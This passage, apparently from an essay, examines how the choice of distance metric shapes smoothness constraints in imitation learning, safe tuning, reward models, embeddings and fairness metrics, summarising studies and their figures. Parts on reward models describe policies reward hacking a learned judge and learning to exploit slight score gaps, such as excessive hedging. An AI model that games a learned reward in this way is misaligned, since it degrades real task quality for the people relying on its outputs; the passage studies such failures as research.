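Researchers came to dispute whether smoothness caused these gains. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while randomly varying over 50 design choices. Spectral normalisation gave the best results overall, but the gradient penalty did only about as well as two ordinary techniques for preventing memorisation, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) and weight decay (which keeps the network's weights small).

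On the four easiest robots, agents performed excellently without a regulariser. Blondé and colleagues had called the penalty necessary on those robots, but limited this claim to their own setup, which ran on ordinary desktop hardware. Without a regulariser, Orsini and colleagues got the best results when the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. They suspect that such slow learning itself acts as a regulariser.

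In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother. Weight decay in the last layer limits how much the output can change, and dropout reduces the Lipschitz constant of each layer. On this view, the larger study supports their claim, because the best-performing methods all enforce smoothness, some directly and others indirectly. The reply is plausible, but it makes the original claim hard to refute, since most things that stop a network from memorising its data also make it smoother.

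Switching to an ordinary regulariser such as weight decay wouldn't avoid the choice of metric either. If a sensor reports millimetres instead of metres, the network needs weights only a thousandth as large to respond equally strongly to the same movement, so weight decay hardly penalises reliance on that sensor.

Orsini and colleagues found that rescaling the inputs, a step many engineers treat as routine, often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm. Rescaling could improve performance considerably or damage it, and the best method differed between robots. On at least one robot, the four-legged Ant, the effect also depended strongly on which regulariser they used. They rescaled the inputs of the policy and critic along with the discriminator's, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the metric.

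Rescaling also changes who sets the metric. Orsini and colleagues tried dividing each reading by its standard deviation in the expert's recordings. Suppose that standard deviation is 1 centimetre for torso height and 0.5 metres per second for forward speed. Crouching by 10 centimetres then counts as a distance of 10, and slowing down by half a metre per second counts as 1. The expert has set how much each difference matters by how consistent it was in each reading. Consistency may be a reasonable guide to what matters to the expert, but a reading can also be steady because nothing in the recordings disturbed it.

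The other option was to use the standard deviation of everything the policy had encountered so far. The metric then changes during training, and the policy influences it. If a robot starts to swing its arm ten times as widely, the standard deviation of the arm's position rises, and a swing of a given size counts as a smaller distance. The constraint then forces the discriminator to give a still arm and a swinging one more similar scores. The safeguard therefore becomes less able to penalise a behaviour as the policy does more of it.

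Adding a constant to every reward changes neither smoothness nor predicted preferences, but it can change what a robot does if the robot can end the episode by falling over. If standing still earns 0.1 per step for 1,000 steps, the total is 100. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward makes that total −100, so the robot does better by falling over at once.

Orsini and colleagues found signs of this in robots whose episodes end when they fall. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, which encourages long episodes, while log D is always negative, which encourages short ones. The positive reward did much better until the researchers corrected for episode length. They concluded that much of the apparent imitation came from the bias towards staying upright.

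### A neater reward without a direction

The experiments so far test whether a policy imitates well while the reward is still being learned. A reward meant as a lasting description of a task should also work for a new policy in changed conditions. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) studied this with experts who perform the same task in different ways.

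In one experiment, five groups of experts crossed a grid from left to right by different routes, with 50 recordings per group. A reward learned without effective regularisation mostly reproduced the recorded routes. Spectral normalisation produced a neater reward, but that reward didn't rise from left to right, so it failed to capture the only thing all the experts had in common.

The Lipschitz constraint could not have supplied this direction, because it permits a reward and its reversal equally. The direction had to come from the recordings, but the smoothed reward did not capture it.

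Ovinnikov and colleagues recovered the direction with a different penalty, which they call causal invariance. It favours state features for which the same weights suit every expert, so moving right contributes a lot to the reward and a detour that only one group takes contributes little. Unlike a smoothness constraint, the method requires recordings labelled by expert. The only evidence from the grid is a visual comparison of maps of the learned rewards.

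The researchers then learned rewards for simulated robots, changed the robots' body masses, and trained policies from scratch on the learned rewards. The table gives these policies' average score on the simulator's own reward, for one of the three learning algorithms the researchers tried.

| Robot | No regulariser | Lipschitz penalty | Causal invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
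| Two-legged walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The Lipschitz penalty greatly improved the results for the walker and the hopper but made the humanoid's much worse. Across all three algorithms, it did better than no regulariser in 11 of 15 comparisons, and causal invariance did better than the Lipschitz penalty in 14 of 15. Many of the scores vary widely between runs, and Ovinnikov and colleagues tuned the strength of their penalty separately for each robot, so small differences mean little. Overall, the results suggest that smoothness usually helps a reward to transfer, and that information about what the experts share helps more.

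### When distance is the reward

The gradient penalty came from a method for generating images, where it helped to estimate the Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance, which the bisimulation metric also uses. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that the Wasserstein distance between the expert's behaviour and the policy's equals the largest gap by which the expert's average reward can exceed the policy's under any reward that satisfies the Lipschitz constraint with L = 1. If everything the policy does lies at distance 3 from everything the expert does, for example, the largest gap is at least 3.

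Dadashi, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin used the other side of this equation in Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (2020). At each step, the method matches the policy's situation and action with the nearest expert examples that earlier steps haven't used up, and the reward falls exponentially with the distance between them. Matching step by step doesn't always minimize the total distance, so the total it produces is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. The method has no discriminator and its reward formula stays fixed throughout training, which avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

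The choice of distance determines which behaviour this method rewards more. Suppose the expert walks at 1 metre per second with its torso at a height of 1.2 metres. One imitator has the right height but moves at 1.5 metres per second, and another has the right speed but crouches at 0.9 metres. In raw units, the fast walker is 0.5 away from the expert and the croucher only 0.3 away, so the croucher gets the higher reward. Dividing each reading by the expert's standard deviation, say 0.05 metres for height and 0.5 metres per second for speed, puts the fast walker at distance 1 and the croucher at distance 6, so the fast walker gets the higher reward.

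Dadashi and colleagues chose this second kind of distance, weighting each coordinate by the inverse of its standard deviation in the demonstrations. For a task with camera images, where distances between pixels mean little, they took the distance from a network trained to align recordings of the same task in time. Under this distance, two images are similar if they show the same stage of the task. That is reasonable for opening a door, but it would not reflect whether the robot had scratched the paint.

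The strong reading of the relocation claim, that choosing a metric fixes the reward, is nearly true here, because only the metric is left to choose once the demonstrations and the exponential formula are given. Unlike a Lipschitz constraint alone, the method specifies which behavior is better, since behavior closer to the expert demonstrations always earns more reward. Only the metric determines how one departure from the demonstrations weighs against another.

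*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) combines the two approaches. It treats imitation as moving one distribution onto another, but learns its reward with spectrally normalised networks, so its metric still depends on the input format.

### Kernels in safe exploration

Engineers who tune real machines have made the assumption about similarity explicit, because a bad setting can break the machine. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning safely, in 2015. It starts from a controller setting known to be safe, measures the machine's performance, and then tries only settings that it can guarantee will perform above a threshold. It learns from measurements rather than human judgements, but the guarantee again depends on similar settings having similar scores.

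SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every untested setting. The user has to supply a kernel k(x, y), which states how closely related the performance of settings x and y is. The user also has to supply a number B that limits how complicated the true function f can be, as measured by the kernel. Together these imply that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ B · √(k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)).

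The square root is a metric, so this is a Lipschitz constraint with B in place of L, and choosing a kernel means choosing a metric.

A common kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two settings can be before measurements at one stop helping to predict performance at the other. With B = 2, the performance of two settings 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.2 if ℓ = 1, but by up to 1.8 if ℓ = 0.1. An engineer who assumes ℓ = 1 when the correct value is 0.1 may therefore damage the machine by trying a setting that the algorithm has certified as safe.

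Fiedler, Menn, Kreisköther and Trimpe criticised this practice in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). They pointed out that implementations usually replace the margin of error that the theory requires with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee. Using the correct margin solves only part of the problem, because it requires a value for B, which engineers have no practical way to find for a function they don't know.

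Their alternative still uses a Gaussian process to pick promising settings, but decides which ones are safe using only a Lipschitz constant, L, and a limit on measurement error. Suppose a setting scores 1 above the safety threshold, the measurement is accurate to within 0.1, and L = 3. Every setting within a distance of 0.3 then counts as safe, because performance should fall by at most 0.9 over that distance. If the true slope is 10, performance could fall by 3 over the same distance and end up about 2 below the threshold.

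An engineer who knows the machine can estimate a maximum slope more easily than B, which has no obvious physical meaning. But a slope depends on how the distance between settings is measured, so someone still has to decide what change in a controller's damping is equivalent to a given change in its stiffness.

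## The metric in reward models for text and image generators

Text answers have no physical quantities like the damping and stiffness that an engineer can measure before deciding how to weigh them in a controller. To determine which answers are similar, developers can count the characters that differ between two answers, compare the vectors that a network calculates from them, have another model paraphrase an answer, or compare the reward model's scores. These methods give different results, and most of them depend on a pretrained network to determine which answers count as close.

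### Flat regions and accurate rewards

Gradient regularisation, the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, needs no distance between answers during training. Ordinary training moves the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. If φ stands for the weights and J(φ) for the expected learned reward, gradient regularisation instead maximises

J(φ) − λ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

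so the policy loses points wherever a small change in its weights would change the reward a lot. To avoid calculating the gradient of a gradient, the researchers take a small step in the weights, calculate the gradient again and use the difference. In one experiment this raised the time for each update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, when generating the answers already took 7.4 seconds.

The argument that this keeps the reward accurate has three steps. First, the penalty is known to steer training towards flat maxima, where small changes in the weights barely lower the expected reward.

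In the second step, a small change in the weights shifts the policy's typical answer slightly. If the expected reward hardly falls, the learned reward can't be steep around that answer. For example, if moving the typical answer by a distance of 2 lowers the reward by at most 0.1, the average downward slope over that distance is at most 0.05.

The third step assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz. Suppose it changes by at most Lδ between answers within a distance δ of each other, while the learned reward changes by more than g between some of them. The learned reward's average loss on human comparisons then exceeds the true reward's by at least

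2 · (σ(g) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

Here σ turns a reward gap into a predicted preference, and P is the probability that two answers from the policy form such a steep pair. With Lδ = 0.1 and g = 2, the bound falls from 0.25 to 0.0025 if one pair in a hundred is steep.

A learned reward can be wrong even if it has no steep pairs, since a constant reward has none. The three steps show that gradient regularisation removes one kind of error, which is all that Ackermann and colleagues claim.

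The second step also fits text poorly. It treats answers as points in a continuous space, scattered around an average answer in a bell curve. If distance is measured in the hidden space of the model being trained, as Ackermann and colleagues suggest, every update to that model's weights could change which answers count as close.

The penalty has its own metric, which measures distance between weights. Suppose a toy network's output is the product of two weights. If both weights are 1, the output is 1 and the squared length of its gradient is 2. If the weights are 10 and 0.1, the output is still 1, but the squared length is about 100, so the penalty is about 50 times as large. Engineers influence this metric when they design the network and choose which weights to include. Ackermann and colleagues, for instance, left the first and last layers out of the small steps they used to estimate the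 penalty.

Their clearest results come from mathematical word problems, where a program can check the final answer. They trained policies with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. The reward came either from a fixed rule or from a small language model that received the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems each policy solved after training. The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point.

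| Policy and source of reward | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger policy solved 37.5 percent of the problems before training, and it lost nearly all of that ability when trained against the judge without regularisation. In a similar run with the smaller policy, the gradient grew as the hacking began.

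The researchers also tested open-ended instructions. The largest policy beat reference answers 59.2 percent of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the final answers, so the result shows that the policy stayed closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, which may differ from people's.

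None of these experiments measured a distance between answers. They are good evidence that the method works, but they don't test whether the true reward is smooth, or under which metric it would be. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a low gradient would give false reassurance where a reward is flat but wrong.

### When equally good answers should tie

Smoothness allows nearby answers to get slightly different rewards. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that even slight differences are harmful when the answers are equally good, because a policy can learn to exploit them. They assume that true quality comes in steps, since people can perceive only a limited number of differences between answers.

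Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". They gave eight answers, six of them correct, to two widely used reward models. The table shows the scores of all but one answer, Simona Halep, who won the women's singles.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
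| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Viswanathan and colleagues summarise such scores with two measures. Discriminative ability is the share of good–bad pairs in which the good answer scores higher by more than some tolerance. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than that tolerance. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3 percent but a specificity of 25 percent. ArmoRM, with a tolerance of 0.008 on its smaller scale, has 58.3 and 18.7 percent respectively.

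Standard benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, so they barely detect low specificity. Suppose the learned reward equals the true quality level plus an error that is always smaller than half a level. It then ranks every better answer above every worse one, but equally good answers almost never tie. If the errors are spread evenly across that range and gaps below a tenth of a level count as ties, the reward separates neighbouring levels 99.5 percent of the time but scores only 19 percent of equally good pairs as ties. No choice of threshold raises the average of these two rates above five sixths, but rounding each score to the nearest level raises both to 100 percent.

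A reward that changes in steps raises the same difficulty as the cracked vase example, because it is Lipschitz only under a metric that already places outputs with different reward levels well apart.

Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the steps from the reward model. They run it four times on each answer, switching off a random 2 percent of the network each time, and use the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. They then use this spread to calculate the probability that two answers' scores differ by less than a threshold. Answers join the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. They give the groups whole-number rewards in order of average score.

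For Skywork V1, the threshold is 10 and the required probability is 80 percent. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, two answers with scores 4 apart pass because their probability is 98 percent, while two with scores 9 apart fail because theirs is 64 percent.

This grouping essentially uses the reward model's implied metric, blurred by the model's uncertainty, so the method can't correct a large error in the scores. If the uncertainty is small, the scores in the table would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in one group. Cabal and Farah would be in another with Sock and Hingis, so two champions would get the same reward as two wrong answers.

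On a benchmark of questions with several good answers, grouping raised the specificity of all four reward models tested and lowered their discriminative ability. Skywork V1's specificity rose by 10 percentage points, while its discriminative ability fell by 2. GRM's specificity rose from 41 to 79 percent, while its discriminative ability fell from 97 to 83 percent.

The researchers then trained policies on four reward models, with three kinds of task and two strengths of KL penalty. Grouped rewards did better than raw ones by more than a standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers found no significant loss in the other 14. The evidence for the lack of loss is weak because each comparison had only three runs. In one case, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 percent because a single run failed, but the fall was not significant because the failure also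 produced a standard deviation of 28 points.

Someone also has to decide which answers are equally good. The researchers set the thresholds for each reward model using 13 prompts they wrote, with answers already sorted into levels. For a question about Wimbledon winners, one can sort the answers using the record books, but a person who asks for "a winner" may still prefer to hear about the singles. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute such preferences to personal context, subjective interpretation or bias, but treating them as noise is a value judgement.

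Another of their experiments makes this judgement explicit. They trained reward models on comparisons, 10 or 20 percent of which favoured hedging words such as "possibly" over equally correct but confident wording. At 20 percent, a policy trained on the raw reward answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino", and its hedging got worse as training went on. Grouping the rewards limited the hedging and preserved the policy's performance on the task. Hedging is clearly a fault in the answer to a riddle, but a word like "possibly" may be essential in an answer about a breast lump.

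### Paraphrases as neighbours

Developers can also define closeness by example. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rewrite each answer in their training data, and then penalised the reward model for scoring the two versions differently. Their training objective for each answer is

(r(answer) − human score)² + 10 · (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))².

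A gap of 0.5 between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase is penalized as much as missing the human score by about 1.6. In effect, the metric sets the distance between every answer and its paraphrase to zero and leaves all other distances unspecified, although the reward model can still score the two differently and incur the penalty.

Wu and colleagues tested the result on a benchmark of 28 kinds of change that should not affect which of two answers is better, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks, adding typing errors, or renaming the variables in a computer program. Existing reward models performed poorly. The accuracy of one fell from over 95 percent to 73 percent when the two answers to each mathematics problem swapped formats for the final result. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by a reward model trained in the standard way and by one trained on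 paraphrases.

| Type of prompt | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty made the reward model less accurate on the original text and, except on safety prompts, more accurate on the changed text. The improvement extended to changes other than paraphrases, which on chat prompts lowered the standard model's accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and the paraphrase-trained model's by 8.3. This supports the case for rough metrics, since training on one kind of similarity made the reward model less sensitive to several other irrelevant differences. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the original scores helped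 less.

This method treats an answer and Llama's rewrite of it as equivalent. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of rewrites by hand and say they can't strictly guarantee that the meaning survives. If Llama rewrote "take doses at least four hours apart" as "take a dose every four hours", the penalty would push the two towards the same score despite the change in meaning. Even a faithful paraphrase can differ in quality from the original. The researchers' benchmark allows for this by requiring only that two answers keep their ranking after both are changed, but the training penalty favours equal scores for an answer and its paraphrase.

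For some changes, such as translating a text into Spanish and back several times, the benchmark used an embedding model to reject any version whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.7. The reversed drug instruction that Frias tested scored 0.96 on a different embedding model, so this threshold may not catch a reversal.

The paraphrase-trained reward model also picked better answers than the standard model. Its choices won up to 59 percent of comparisons when each model chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt or chose answers for further training. But Llama 3 70B judged these comparisons, and it had also written the paraphrases. Any errors it makes about meaning would affect both the metric and the test of the metric.

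### A Lipschitz constant without a scale

A similarity metric seems easier to choose for image generators, because they work on arrays of numbers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it can produce a guess at the finished image in latent space, a compressed form that a decoder turns into pixels. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) wanted a reward for every guess without decoding and scoring all 50. They scored three and estimated each of the others as a weighted average of those scores, giving more weight to a scored guess if its latent vector pointed in a similar direction to that of the unscored guess.

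The justification assumes that images close together in latent space have similar rewards, which is a Lipschitz assumption. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 156,800 pairs of guesses from the same generation runs, dividing the difference in reward by the distance in latent space. They rescaled each reward to run from 0 to 1 but did not rescale the distances. The largest ratio was 0.0018 for one reward model and 0.0025 for each of the other three. Zhang and colleagues call these values consistently small and conclude that rewards are generally Lipschitz in latent space.

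Whether a constant of 0.0025 is small depends on how we measure the distance between images. Suppose 16,384 numbers describe each latent image, a typical size for such generators, and two images differ by 1 in every number. The straight-line distance between them is the square root of 16,384, which is 128. The constant then allows their rewards to differ by 0.32, about a third of the full range. If we instead measured distance as the typical difference per number, the same images would be at distance 1, and the same limit on their rewards would correspond to a constant of 0.32.

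Any finite set of distinct points also has a largest ratio, even if the underlying function jumps. The measured maximum is only a lower bound on the true constant, and it was measured on images from a generator that had not yet been trained on the rewards. A policy trained to maximize the rewards may produce images where the reward is much steeper.

The ratios can still be compared with one another because the units cancel. For the reward model that scores beauty, the average ratio is about a tenth of the largest, and 99 percent of the ratios are below 39 percent of the largest. Steep changes were therefore rare in these runs.

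A test of the estimated rewards is more informative. Estimates from three scored guesses reached between 0.45 and 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern. Zhang and colleagues also tried estimates from only the first and last guesses. Weighting these by latent similarity gave a smaller average error than interpolating between them for all four reward models, but agreement in pattern was better for two and slightly worse for the other two. Distance in latent space evidently provides some information about reward, but not much.

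### Whether distances between embeddings mean anything

For text, the nearest equivalent of a latent vector is an embedding. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that for some models the cosine similarity between embeddings is arbitrary.

Their example is a recommender system that gives each user and each film a vector and predicts how well they match by multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply every film's first coordinate by 10 and divide every user's by 10, the predictions stay the same, but the films become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Rescaling the second coordinate instead gives −0.98. The data give no reason to prefer one of these versions, because they all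 make the same predictions.

In one extreme case, a permissible rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of 0, which again produces the discrete metric.

This freedom to rescale exists when the penalty against overfitting applies to the predictions, because rescaling then leaves the penalty unchanged. If the penalty applies to the user and film vectors separately, the similarities are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best ones. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may have different penalties, each affecting the scale of the coordinates.

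Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the fault lies in the training. Requiring every item vector to have length 1 throughout training removes this freedom, because most rescalings would break the rule. Many modern embedding models are trained this way. Setting the vectors to length 1 afterwards doesn't help, because training has already settled on one of the arbitrary scales.

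Bouhsine's proof overlooks some special cases. When shortened to length 1, the two films above are about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.34 and their second by 0.45 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises their similarity from 0 to 0.8. With many more items pointing in varied directions, no such rescaling keeps every length at 1, so the reply holds for most realistic models.

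Even a unique similarity can be wrong for a reward. Bouhsine writes that "choosing a distance function is not a neutral algorithmic decision", because it commits the user to a view of which differences carry meaning. Cosine similarity, for example, assumes that differences in vector length carry no meaning. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a particular embedding model. Developers could run this check before building a safeguard on cosine similarity, but they couldn't use it to decide whether the dose of a medicine should matter more than the wording.

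*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models with the usual final layer, which multiplies the last hidden vector by fixed weights. Doubling the vector's length doubles the reward, but the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 1, so their cosine distance is 0. The reward therefore violates the Lipschitz constraint under cosine distance, however large L is, even though it is automatically smooth under straight-line distance.

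The difference matters in practice because Hong and colleagues identify an excessive spread in the lengths of these vectors as the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar inputs. A constraint based on straight-line distance would permit the resulting extreme scores, while one based on cosine distance would forbid them along with any legitimate use of length. Hong and colleagues instead penalise the reward model when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. In one test, policies trained with the improved reward model wrote answers that were 40 percent shorter and won 7 percent more often.

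### Values inherited from the base model

Hidden vectors come from a network that was trained to predict text before it was trained on preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated what a reward model keeps from that earlier stage. They compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

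Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, which psychologists call agency, more than those built on Gemma did. The Gemma models favoured words about relationships, or communion. On average, a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. An earlier comparison used two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

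Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the original language models, which already assigned different probabilities to these words before preference training. They compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, and in every pair "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama and "Love" of Gemma. The gap tended to grow with model size. When they trained their own reward models from both families on identical data, the difference persisted to a surprising degree as they added more.

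They conclude that choosing a base model is as much a choice of values as of performance. If a safeguard measures similarity in the reward model's hidden space, that choice also determines the distances. A developer who picks Llama for its benchmark scores also accepts the distances it learned from Meta's training data, and may never look at them. Preference annotators have no say in the initial distances, and can change them only as far as preference training reshapes the network.

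The study measured scores for very short answers, not distances between long ones, so it doesn't show how strongly a preference for freedom or love would distort a metric. A metric from a different model family would be a more independent check, but it would bring in that family's values, and someone would have to choose the family.

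## Asking people which cases are similar

A metric from Llama or Gemma contains preferences that nobody chose deliberately. Developers could instead ask people which cases are alike and fit a metric to their answers. This is worth doing only if similarity judgements have an advantage over the preference judgements that annotators already give. They might be easier to give or depend less on the annotator's values. Researchers in fairness and robotics have looked for both advantages, mostly in small studies.

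### Questions for a fair-minded judge

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, the computer scientist Christina Ilvento starts from a judge who recognises similar cases but can't write down a formula for similarity. The judge knows the field, answers honestly and consistently, and has no explicit biases. If there are several judges, they agree on every answer.

A judge could give distances as numbers, such as 0.3 between two applicants, but Ilvento expects people to find this difficult and to struggle to stay consistent. It should be easier to say whether applicant A is more like B or C, a question researchers call a triplet query. A thousand applicants allow about 500 million triplet queries, so an algorithm has to choose a small fraction to ask.

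Ilvento's algorithm takes one applicant as a representative and uses triplet queries to sort the others by their similarity to that person. Sorting 999 people takes about 9,000 comparisons. The judge then gives numerical distances for the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two distances differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm splits the list in half, and the judge gives distances for the ends of each half. This repeats until the end distances of each section are within the tolerance, and the algorithm assigns everyone in the section the lower one. With a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gives at most 140 distances for each representative instead of 999.

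With five representatives, the judge gives at most 700 numbers instead of 4,985, but also answers about 45,000 triplet queries, each of which is easier than giving a number.

For every other pair of applicants, the algorithm uses the largest lower bound on their distance that the triangle inequality gives. This is the safer error for fairness, because underestimating distances leads to more equal treatment than the judge would require.

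For a learned reward, underestimating a distance does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a representative answer to a medical question is at distance 0.5 from both a correct dose and a dangerous one. The lower bound on the distance between those two answers is 0, so the constraint would force them to have the same reward. The triangle inequality also gives an upper bound of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A safeguard built on upper bounds would miss more errors, but it wouldn't suppress a difference in reward that the judge's own metric allows.

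The number of representatives can also be large. Ilvento gives an example with points scattered over a square, in which 31 percent of the points have at least 4 percent of all points within a distance of 0.1. The paper's formula requires about 155 randomly chosen representatives for a guarantee with 95 percent confidence. Even then, an estimated distance can be up to 0.6 too low, and the guarantee covers only pairs with at least one point in a crowded region. Ilvento calls such guarantees conservative and expects cleverer choices of representatives to do better.

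The metric is still not neutral, because the method assumes a fair-minded judge at the start. Ilvento leaves open who should judge, and asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of the judges. To detect unconscious bias, Ilvento suggests asking judges whether a feature such as race should affect an answer. If they say no, other judges answer the same question with that feature removed. This could expose even a bias that all the judges share. Fleisher objected that averaging their answers can't do this. But it is probably impossible to remove every sign of race or gender from a person's file.

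Real judges will also disagree. Ilvento would settle small disagreements by taking the smaller distance and large ones by discussion. Suppose one judge puts two applicants 0.1 apart and another puts them 0.6 apart. Taking the smaller distance lets any one judge require similar treatment, while taking the larger lets any one judge permit different treatment. Whoever writes the rule for combining distances decides which of these powers each judge has.

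### Guarantees that hold on average

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), avoid reconstructing the metric at all. A panel of experts estimates the distances for a limited number of randomly chosen pairs of people. The estimates may be noisy as long as the errors average out. The scoring rule f then has to satisfy

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ average of d(x, x′) + τ

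for every set of pairs in a large collection, where τ is a small tolerance. The sets can overlap, and simple criteria define them, such as pairs in which both people have a steady job and no missed payments.

The collection has to be large because broad averages hide differences within groups. Suppose one ethnic group has better credit than another on average. A rule that compares only the two groups as wholes could score everyone in the first group above everyone in the second, even when the person in the first has bad credit and the person in the second has good credit. Adding a set that pairs the qualified members of both groups rules this out.

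The number of judged pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. Suppose each set contains at least 5 percent of all pairs, with τ = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the bound from Kim and colleagues then requires about 34,000 judged pairs for a million sets and about 61,000 for a trillion. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the metric is, so the method works even when nobody could learn the metric itself.

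The guarantee extends to most individual pairs in a set of similar people. If the average distance in a set is 0.01 and τ is 0.04, the average gap between scores is at most 0.05. At most a quarter of the pairs can then have a gap above 0.2, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.05.

For a learned reward, the exceptions are a problem because training pushes the policy toward them. Suppose a thousand answers all deserve the same reward, but one of them scores 1 too high. About 0.2 percent of the pairs include that answer, so it raises the average gap by only 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.04, the constraint still holds, yet the policy can learn to produce that answer every time. An average guarantee suits a fixed population of loan applicants much better than the output of a policy that changes in response to its scores.

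### What people said about defendants

Most studies that collect fairness judgements from people use data on COMPAS, a tool that helps American judges decide bail by predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published records of more than 7,000 defendants from one county in Florida.

For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed quality checks. Each participant rated how likely the same 200 defendants were to reoffend and decided whether to grant each one bail. The survey took 71 minutes on average, or about 21 seconds per defendant. At that pace, the 45,000 triplet queries above would take one judge more than 260 hours.

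Participants who perceived the same level of risk often made different decisions. On average they granted bail to 19 percent of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant released 77 percent of them and at least one other released none. A shared metric could accommodate this disagreement, because two judges can agree that a pair of defendants is equally risky and still set different risk thresholds for bail.

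Wang and colleagues inferred which defendants were similar from the risk ratings instead of asking participants directly, so their metrics are close to implied metrics and can't show whether similarity is easier to judge than risk. Participants also gained or lost ten cents on each bail decision, depending on whether the defendant had reoffended, which gave them a reason to predict well but not to be fair. The learned metrics reproduced participants' comparisons significantly better than straight-line distance between the defendants' features did, but were only slightly better at predicting the ratings.

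In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each and asked whether the two people in a pair should get the same prediction. An algorithm then looked for the most accurate rule that respected each student's answers.

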